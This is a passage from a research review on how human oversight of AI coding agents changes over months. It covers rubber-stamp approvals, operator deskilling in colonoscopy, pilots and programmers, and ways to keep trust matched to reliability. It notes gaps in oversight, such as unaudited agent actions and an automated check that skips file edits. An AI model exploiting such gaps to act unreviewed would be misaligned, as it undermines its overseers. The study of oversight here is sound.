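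Developers who allowed agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review when the agent did ask, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

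Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who take more risks may simply run into more incidents, since awareness presumably doesn't cause carelessness. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of seven types of action.

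All of this is self-reported, and Wu and colleagues surveyed each person once. They didn't measure how often the agents failed, so some of the developers who approved without looking may have had very reliable agents and little to lose.

Some evidence also suggests that people check less where more can go wrong. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, but complex tasks also give agents more chances to make mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when person and agent wrote it together and 0.12 when the person wrote it alone. An automatic scanner counted the weaknesses, and the projects may have differed, so weaker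 checking may not explain the gap.

On balance, the evidence shows that users become more permissive with experience and say they are somewhat selective about what they check. It doesn't establish whether they get better at matching their trust to agents' reliability or become careless. The main evidence for better matching is a rise in interruptions, which has several other explanations. People also dropped some checks, but agents improved over the same months, and some of those checks may not have been worth making.

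### The missing measurements

None of these studies measured how many bad actions the same people caught in their first month and in their sixth. Anthropic could measure this by repeating its test, which swapped the text of one prompt, with the same users on their own projects over several months.

The agents' true failure rates for each type of task are missing too. Suppose the engineer answers 50 approval prompts a day. If 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, the engineer will see one about every eight years, and approving prompts without checking them is easy to defend unless the loss would be enormous. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the engineer will see one about every four weeks. Companies have published how often users approve prompts, but not what share of those prompts should have been refused.

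Nearly all the evidence comes from software development, where people can run tests, compare versions and often undo a mistake. Software engineering made up almost half of the agent actions that Anthropic observed across its business customers in early 2026, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that supervision may develop differently where checking the agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. For example, a hospital pharmacist or a bank's payments clerk may have nothing like a test suite.

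People outside software are adopting agents quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual Codex users who aren't developers has grown 137-fold since August 2025. But the only experiment here with people outside software, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, took participants about 11 minutes and simulated a single day of email, travel and shopping. None of these studies followed people who supervise agents in finance, health care or business operations, so it is unknown whether they also approve more and check less after six months.

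## Do operators lose the skills they need to catch errors or take over?

An engineer who reads every change can still approve a faulty migration if they no longer understand migrations well enough to see the fault. Bainbridge expected supervisors' skills to decline as machines improved, but none of the studies of agent users tested whether this happens. The closest evidence comes from airline pilots, doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI help, and people who learned or solved problems with a chatbot.

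### Three effects that look alike

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after a period of automated help. Suppose the agent is unavailable one day in June, and an engineer writes a migration by hand, badly. The engineer may have been able to do it in January and lost the skill through lack of practice. Or the engineer may never have learned, because the agent has written every migration since the company adopted its current database. Or the engineer may still have the skill but try less hard after getting used to help, in which case they would do well after a day or two of working alone.

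Strictly speaking, deskilling means only the fading of skills from lack of practice. An engineer who never learned a skill needs teaching, while one who is merely out of the habit of using it may need very little help.

| Effect | Who is most at risk | What a study needs in order to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill fades from disuse | Experts who stop practising | Unaided tests before and after, and a similar group that kept practising |
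| Skill never develops | Beginners, and experts facing something new | Random assignment to learn with or without help, then a later unaided test on new problems |
| Effort drops | Anyone used to having help | Repeated unaided tests, or a reward for good results, to see whether performance recovers |

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, explains how to separate such effects in studies of fact-checking. One quantity, the tool-removal cost, is the difference between how well people perform with and without a tool at a given time. If the engineer finds 8 of 10 planted faults with an AI reviewer and 5 of 10 without it, the tool-removal cost is 3 in 10. This doesn't show that the engineer has lost skill, because they may have found only 5 in 10 before the AI reviewer existed.

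Trattner measures how earlier use of a tool affected people by comparing their later unaided performance with that of two other groups, one that practises the task without AI and one that does something unrelated for the same length of time. If the AI users do worse than the first group but better than the second, they learned something from working with the AI, but less than they could have learned without it.

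### Doctors who lost their AI for the day

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI colonoscopy software in late 2021. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the AI-free days in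 the three months after. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Budzyń and colleagues also express the fall as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no change. Before the software arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 226 patients and none in 569, so the odds were 0.40. Afterwards, they found one in 145 patients and none in 503, so the odds were 0.29. The ratio of the later odds to the earlier odds is 0.73, or 0.69 after adjusting for differences between the patients (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

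The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed over that half-year could have contributed to the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients seen before and after differed in several ways, and that adjusting for these differences may not have removed their effect. The study also does not report how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy did not change. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as a reason for further research rather than an established effect.

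If the fall was real, the doctors probably didn't forget what an adenoma looks like within three months, because they had decades of experience and never stopped doing colonoscopies. They may instead have changed how they search. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI was marking it. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks might search less widely when the AI is off.

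van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, offer a more favourable reading. They suggest that doctors who can count on the software to spot growths may redirect their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This does no harm while the software is on, but becomes unsafe if nobody maintains the skills needed when it is off or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

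### Doctors who gave their AI back

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) that looked 5 mm or larger, whether or not it was an adenoma.

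Among the experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between doctors but not between their patients, was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the researchers found no significant difference between the rates before and after AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34).

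These results contradict the Polish ones less than they seem to. The Polish interval and the one for Norway's experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a fall from about 28% to between 23% and 26% would fit both. By a rough calculation, if AI had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a gap this large between the odds ratios about 7% of the time. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish one less likely, but doesn't rule out a modest one.

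The trial was also a weak test of deskilling in experienced doctors, because the software didn't help them. They found polyps in 26.7% of colonoscopies while using it, a slightly smaller share than before. If they mostly ignored its marks, they had little reason to search differently. The less experienced doctors benefited from the AI, but they were still learning, and ordinary improvement over two years could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

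Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The doctors in Poland worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas those in Norway had stopped using it. If a Norwegian doctor searched carelessly during the first 20 colonoscopies without the software and then recovered, an average over 100 or more would hardly change.

### The Japanese study and the letters about it

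Okumura and colleagues spent three years following doctors at one Japanese centre who did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, the analysis covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies, with similar patients in the AI and non-AI groups. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline. Those who started with a rate of at least 25% improved, even when working without the software, while those who started lower stayed about the same. None of the doctors were beginners, and the research team included developers of the software.

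In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of colonoscopies without AI but only 0.7% of those with it. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths while they miss dangerous ones.

Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, at 31 cancers against 16. The cancers also averaged about 2 cm across, so large that the software should have made little difference to finding them. The group thinks the patients more likely differed in ways the matching missed. That is plausible, but such differences could also have hidden a decline in the doctors' unaided detection. The group also says that the doctors switched constantly between the two methods, which makes their effects hard to separate.

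| | Budzyń and colleagues (Poland) | Pedersen and colleagues (Norway) | Okumura and colleagues (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | No beginners |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 3,274 without AI | Over 4,700, with and without AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | Before it arrived, then on AI-free days | Before and after a period of using it | Alongside AI use for three years |
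| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
| Change in finds without AI | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% (experienced doctors) | No decline |

An engineer's catch rate could hide the same problem, staying level while the engineer catches more misspelt labels and fewer deleted tables.

Engineers may end up in the same position as the Polish doctors. Anthropic's automated check blocks risky commands but skips edits to files inside a project. An engineer who comes to rely on it for commands might start reading the unchecked edits less closely too.

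### What pilots forget

The doctors in these studies kept doing colonoscopies, but the engineer may have stopped writing migrations. Research on pilots better shows what happens to skills that people stop using. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots until they were proficient, then had them stop flying for four months. The pilots retained hand-eye skills well, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, deteriorated significantly.

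Airline pilots fly regularly, but much of the work is automated. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a simulator for about five hours. Only two said they ever practised with the autopilot and related aids switched off, but the group still flew fairly well by hand. On an arrival route, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases with the least automation and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

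The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. All 16 had learned to do this in their original training, but none still practised it. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no errors. Most could still operate the old navigation equipment, but the serious errors came from failing to check the chart and work out what to do next.

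The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of failures. Noticing that something was wrong was rarely the difficulty.

| | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a problem | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Compared other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

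All five pilots who didn't compare altimeters left their assigned altitude. Similarly, an engineer might notice that a migration looks odd but approve it without running the query that would show why.

Pilots' thoughts also wandered more when automation was flying. When researchers asked at intervals what they were thinking about, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time with the least automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the automation does, and lose them if they don't. But the study tested only 16 people, once each, so it is just as possible that some pilots are less attentive both on autopilot and when navigating by themselves.

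The study didn't test the pilots before they began using automation, so it can't prove that their skills had faded. It's reasonable to conclude that their navigation skills had, since all of them had once been trained in navigation, but some may never have been good at diagnosing instrument failures. Pilots who reported practising such failures in refresher training did no better than the others, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar ones.

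Manual skills can also decline. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy use of automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. Casner and colleagues also saw some rustiness, and warn that their findings may not hold for future pilots who get less initial practice.

### Skills that people never learn

Even experienced engineers have to learn from scratch when their company adopts something new. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how well programmers learn in that situation. The 52 participants, most with at least seven years' experience, did two short tasks using a Python library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant, which was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The session took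 about an hour.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The difference was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

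Scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. The 12 who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged less than 40%. Another 12, who asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written, averaged 65% or more. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

This experiment shows poorer learning rather than forgetting, since the library was new to everyone, and it doesn't show whether the gap would last. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study of 55 students that repeated its quiz after 48 hours. Students with AI wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but did worse on the quiz about it immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). The gap was the same two days later, so they had learned less but did not forget any faster. Just after finishing, only 48% of the students with AI could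 accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 85% of those who had worked without it.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of them:

- Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 secondary-school students either an ordinary AI tutor, one that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The ordinary tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. The tutor that gave hints raised practice scores even more and did no detectable harm.
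- Barcaui tested 120 students 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.
- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later.

Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who could cheaply ask an AI for help with logic puzzles improved less than people without AI, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. AI may even help trainee doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, though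 the study covered only six doctors and did not assign them at random.

Evidence spanning years comes from schools. Trattner describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. The students chose when to start, so the result depends on assumptions about how their marks would have changed without AI.

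On this evidence, the engineer should worry most about whatever the company has introduced since the agent arrived. If the company began using a new type of database index in March and the agent has created every such index since, the engineer may be approving code they have never understood.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens in the minutes after people lose an AI's help. In three experiments with 1,222 people, a randomly chosen half worked on problems with an AI that could supply the answers. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

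| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment selected people with a test taken before the AI was available. Its gap in problems solved was 0.20 standard deviations, down from 0.45 in the first, and its difference in skipping could be due to chance.

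Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so fading skills can't explain these results. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels harder to people who have just had instant answers. That fits the extra skipping, especially since pay didn't depend on the answers. But the people without AI had just worked through similar problems by hand, so they may have been better warmed up. Paying for correct answers, or testing everyone again the next day, would help distinguish these explanations.

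The effect may also depend on the task. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) asked people about a workplace problem they had just analysed with or without AI, and found no sign that earlier AI use had harmed their unaided answers. People with less education did slightly better after using it. But the questions were about the same problem, so people could reuse what the AI had told them.

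If the engineer's difficulty in June is of this kind, it may pass within hours. That doesn't help much in an emergency, when the engineer has to take over at once from an agent that has just damaged the orders table.

### Which skills a supervisor needs

An engineer who supervises an agent doesn't need every skill used by one who writes all the code. Shen and Tamkin divide programming into writing code, reading it, debugging it and understanding the concepts behind it. They consider the last three crucial for overseeing an AI's work, and expect remembering exact syntax to matter less. An engineer can look up a forgotten command, but won't think to check whether a migration will lock the orders table unless they know that migrations can do this.

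The skills of judging work and doing it may well fade at different rates, because supervision gives practice only in judging. An engineer who reads an agent's changes every day gets practice at reading code, but if the agent rarely fails, gets almost no practice at recognising faults and none at repairing them. An engineer who has begun to skim the changes gets little practice even at reading.

Diagnosis looks like the weakest skill. Most of the pilots noticed a problem, but fewer investigated it properly. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind the other group in debugging, and the gap was smallest in reading code. These comparisons involve few people, and the causes differ, since the pilots had probably lost a skill and the programmers had never gained one.

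Nobody seems to have measured both the ability to catch errors and the ability to take over in the same operators over several months. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that the longer studies of people working with AI track how much they rely on it, not whether they can still reason without it. A better study would test every few months whether operators can find planted faults, explain what is wrong, and do the work themselves. Comparing them with colleagues who still write their own migrations would show whether a decline came from supervising an agent.

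A modest loss of skill probably matters less for catching errors than leaving some changes unread. Suppose the engineer used to catch half of the faults in the changes they read and now catches 40%, a proportional drop about as large as the fall in the Polish detection rate. If they read every change, they still catch 40% of all faults, while an engineer who has lost no skill but reads only a random half of the changes catches 25%.

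Taking over differs from catching errors because partial success may be worth little. An engineer who can do only four of the five steps needed to restore the orders table can't restore it. Approving changes also exercises this skill least, so the engineer could lose it while still catching errors at the same rate. The obvious remedy is regular practice without the agent, and at least one person at the company needs to be able to do the whole job.

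## Does better information keep trust matched to reliability?

An engineer who could write every migration without the agent may still not know how often the agent gets one wrong. A company can warn people about the agent's weaknesses, show a confidence figure or explanation beside each change, report past results, or let people practise catching real failures.

Information like this improves calibration only if it moves trust in the right direction for each kind of task. The engineer in the earlier example expects the agent to get 94% of every kind of task right, but it gets 98% of settings changes and 90% of migrations right. A general warning that AI makes mistakes might lower both expectations to 90%. The engineer would then be right about migrations but 8 points too low on settings changes, so the average error would stay at 4 points. A warning that lowered only the expectation for migrations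 to 90% would cut the average error to 2 points.

### Warnings about limits

A warning can give people realistic expectations of an AI before they first see it fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this on 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI that looks for skin cancer in images of moles. For each of 15 cases, they saw the image, the AI's score for the likelihood of cancer, a second score for how far to rely on the first, and a map of the areas that influenced the AI. Before the cases, one group saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unsure predictions, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

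People rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the AI's limits changed how well these ratings matched its performance, but only on some of the researchers' six measures of performance. It did not reliably change answers to a trust questionnaire at the end. Whether the examples were confident or unsure did not matter either.

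The researchers concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than anything they had learned in advance. Which set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust ratings were calibrated, and the advance information explained only about 3% more. But the 31% probably exaggerates what people learned from the cases, because the set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. If everyone rated the AI at 70% whatever they saw, their ratings would be perfect for a set on which it was 70% accurate and 20 points too high for a set on which it was 50% accurate, so the set would explain all the variation in calibration even though nobody had noticed a difference.

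Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The session took about half an hour, too short to show whether a warning's effect lasts. The drivers who used cruise control forgot its limits unless they encountered them on the road, which suggests that the effect may fade.

### Displays of uncertainty

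People given a single figure can't see how much results can vary, so a range or a confidence score might show them when to be careful. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested such displays with 51 gig drivers in four US cities, whose income was at stake. The drivers used a tool that suggested which hours to work, based on what other drivers had earned at those times in August 2023. They used it for seven days within a two-week period and could ignore its advice.

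Each driver saw one of four displays. The first gave a single figure for the week's expected earnings, and the second gave one for each day. The third gave an average, a pessimistic figure and an optimistic figure for the week and for each hour. The fourth gave the same figures but described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you will earn".

| Display | Trust before use | Daily trust | Trust at the end | Kept relying on the tool |
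|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly figure | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 32% |
| Daily figures | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 59% |

Trust is on a scale from 1 to 5. The last three columns are estimates from statistical models, which are more useful for comparing the displays than as averages.

Ranges raised trust before anyone had used the tool, unless the wording was hedged. Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by making errors more visible. By the end, trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Drivers who saw daily figures or hedged ranges relied on the tool more than those who saw a weekly figure, though they did not trust it more.

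The reliance result is shaky. A driver counted as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey, so anyone who left the study counted as having stopped relying on it. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished the study. The two significant differences in reliance were also borderline, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the six comparisons the researchers made.

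All four displays used forecasts from the same method, so the differences in trust before use can't reflect differences in accuracy. At least some displays must have produced too much or too little trust, but the study can't show which, because it compared trust with drivers' impressions of the tool's accuracy. Trust was about half a point higher on days when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as predicted, but a tool that always predicted too little would also do well by that standard.

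The researchers interviewed four drivers who had seen ranges. Three liked the ranges, but all three paid particular attention to the optimistic figure. Two found the pessimistic figure hard to believe, and one of these lost trust in the tool because of it. An engineer who reads that an agent fails on 0.1% to 5% of migrations may similarly remember the 0.1%.

Confidence scores may also be wrong. If an agent reports 95% confidence in each of 100 migrations, about 95 should succeed, and someone has to check whether they do. When an AI gives several scores, they can conflict. In one of the skin-cancer cases, the AI gave a 98 out of 100 likelihood of cancer but a reliability score of only 11, a combination that a layperson could hardly know how to interpret.

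### Explanations

An explanation could help an operator judge whether the reasoning behind a change is sound, but Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that most people won't make the effort to study each one. People instead form a general opinion of the AI, and may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, followed 171 people for seven days. Each day, participants prepared for a short quiz about a text, with help from a system that seemed to pick out the important passages. The researchers secretly chose the passages themselves, so they could control when the system failed. On the fourth day, it directed 82 participants to the wrong passages.

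Some participants could read a general explanation of how the system worked. If it failed during their use, they also received a notice that one of its models had malfunctioned and that the problem had been fixed, and they could see which passages it should have chosen. The other participants received no explanation.

While the system worked, explanations made no significant difference to trust. On the first day, average trust was 86 out of 100 with explanations and 85 without. On the day of the failure, it was 74 among the people affected and 87 among everyone else. A day later, it had recovered to 85 among affected people who had an explanation and 80 among those who had none, a gap that could be due to chance.

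Trust rose significantly more between those two days in the group with explanations. But the two groups' averages over both days were almost the same, which implies that the group with explanations had lost more trust on the day of the failure. The notice may have made people more aware of the mistake and then reassured them that it wouldn't happen again. The system worked properly afterwards, but the notice might have restored trust just as quickly if the repair had failed.

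Explanations would help the engineer most if they identified which other changes to check. For example, if the engineer learns that a migration failed because two customer records shared an email address, they can look for other migrations that involve duplicate addresses. A general description of how the agent works would not narrow the search in this way.

Seven days is still much shorter than six months. Zafari and colleagues first tried a seven-week version of the study, but only 13 of 75 participants completed it.

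### Feedback on results

Feedback lets the engineer compare what they expected with what happened. It made students warier of a misleading chatbot, but a long run of good news can make people less wary. A monthly total for each kind of task would give the engineer the same facts without constant reassurance. Chen and colleagues interviewed four drivers while designing their tool, and two asked to compare its estimates with their earnings, but the finished version couldn't show this.

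Separate totals matter because people use an AI's work on familiar tasks to judge its work on tasks they don't understand. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people whether an AI had identified pictures correctly. Half judged animals and half judged shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as a cat or a circle. Others showed obscure animals or invented shapes, and on these people did no better than guessing. The odds that people accepted the AI's answer on an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly.

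This is a reasonable guide when an agent is equally good at both kinds of task. But an engineer who sees the agent handle simple settings changes perfectly may overestimate how well it handles migrations, where its mistakes are harder to spot.

Little research has examined feedback that arrives late. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* collected trust ratings from 53 people over several weeks as they did visual searches with an AI's help, and predicted the ratings largely from types of delayed feedback. This result doesn't establish whether the feedback made their trust more accurate.

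### Cues about the operator's own reliance

Software could also monitor the operator and step in when they seem to rely on the agent too much or too little. If the engineer approves a migration in eight seconds, the software could show that 3 of the last 60 migrations failed. If they spend ten minutes on every label change, it could show that the last 90 label changes someone checked had no faults. Research cited in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* recommends considering the person's own chance of being right as well as the AI's. Relying on a mediocre AI can make sense for someone who would do worse alone.

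Researchers have observed how drivers respond to a comparable cue, Tesla's attention reminders, for a month, though these reminders appear only when drivers pay too little attention. Drivers learned to satisfy them without looking at the road. An engineer who gets a message after every fast approval could likewise learn to wait ten seconds before clicking.

### Practice with real failures

Experiencing a failure may teach people more than reading about one. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this on engineering students supervising a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. In training, it worked perfectly for one group and missed two of ten faults for the other.

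The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only received the warning overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. Only 23 people took part, so these percentages probably represent 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The group that had experienced missed alarms had also been checking the system more often while no alarm was showing, making 19 information requests a minute compared with the other group's 14.

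When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, similar shares of the two groups overlooked it (22% and 18%). The untrained group had apparently learned the same lesson from one real failure. The advantage of training is that operators experience their first failure where it can't do any harm.

The lesson did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, cited by Bahner and colleagues, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more for missed alarms. Likewise, an engineer who has practised spotting bad migrations may be no better at noticing that the agent never ran a scheduled backup, so training should include each kind of failure that matters.

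People can check more and still miss the error. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. The two experiments suggest that training can make people check more, at least for the rest of a session, but they don't show whether the effect lasts until the next month.

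### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt a quick decision to make people think. In medicine, they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. One group decided before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Another saw the advice only if they clicked a button, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other groups either saw the advice immediately with an explanation, and sometimes a confidence score, or had no AI.

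People who used the forcing designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation. They still followed some wrong advice on items they would have got right without the AI. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more, so the designs may be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept advice without checking it.

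These designs also take time. A 30-second wait before each of 50 changes would add 25 minutes to the engineer's day. If only three of those changes are migrations, delaying just the migrations would add 90 seconds. Making a full decision first takes even longer, because the engineer would have to plan each migration before seeing the agent's version. It would be quicker to write down which tables a migration should touch and then compare that list with the agent's version.

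The participants couldn't switch the delay off, but many users of coding agents can, and they have already changed their settings to avoid prompts. A design that works in an experiment may no longer protect users after a month if they dislike it enough to disable it.

### Repairing trust after a failure

After a bad failure, an operator may trust an agent less than it deserves, especially if the supplier has fixed the fault. Pareek and colleagues tested four kinds of message meant to restore trust. Their AI identified 80% of the first ten pictures correctly, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, four groups of people each saw a different message: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement that the AI's model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message.

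The period of poor performance lowered average trust by 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 7, for both animals and shapes. Better performance alone restored only part of the lost trust. People who learned of an update ended up trusting the AI about 0.7 points more than those who saw no message. Their trust was also higher than participants' trust before the AI failed. An apology was the next most effective message, and denial was the least effective.

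The AI was equally accurate for all five groups, so the extra trust came from the wording. By the end, it had identified 18 of 30 pictures correctly, yet people who had read about the update trusted it more than participants had after the first ten pictures, when it had identified 8 of 10. If they believed the model had changed, they had some reason to disregard the bad stretch. But they had seen the new model get 8 of 10 right, the same as the original in its first ten, so they had no reason to trust it more.

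After a real update, the engineer should at first be more careful, because that is when they know least about the agent. If the word "updated" makes people relax instead, they will check the agent least during that period. The experiment took a median of 14 minutes, so the extra trust might fade with longer use, but by then the engineer may already have approved some bad migrations.

Apologies and promises contain no information about how often an agent will fail. A better message would describe what went wrong, list earlier changes that may have the same fault, and state how many similar changes have passed a thorough check since the repair. Trust could then recover as the evidence builds up.

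### A reliability report for the engineer

The engineer could combine the more promising measures in a monthly report. Here is an invented example for an agent that makes 50 changes a day over 20 working days.

**Model last changed:** 1 June. **Period covered:** 1–26 June.

| Task | Changes made | Thoroughly checked | Failures found | Plausible failure rate | Latest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
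| Settings changes | 900 | 90, chosen at random | 0 | Up to 3.3% | None |
| Database migrations | 60 | 60 | 3 | 1.4% to 12.4% | 24 June: would have deleted old orders |
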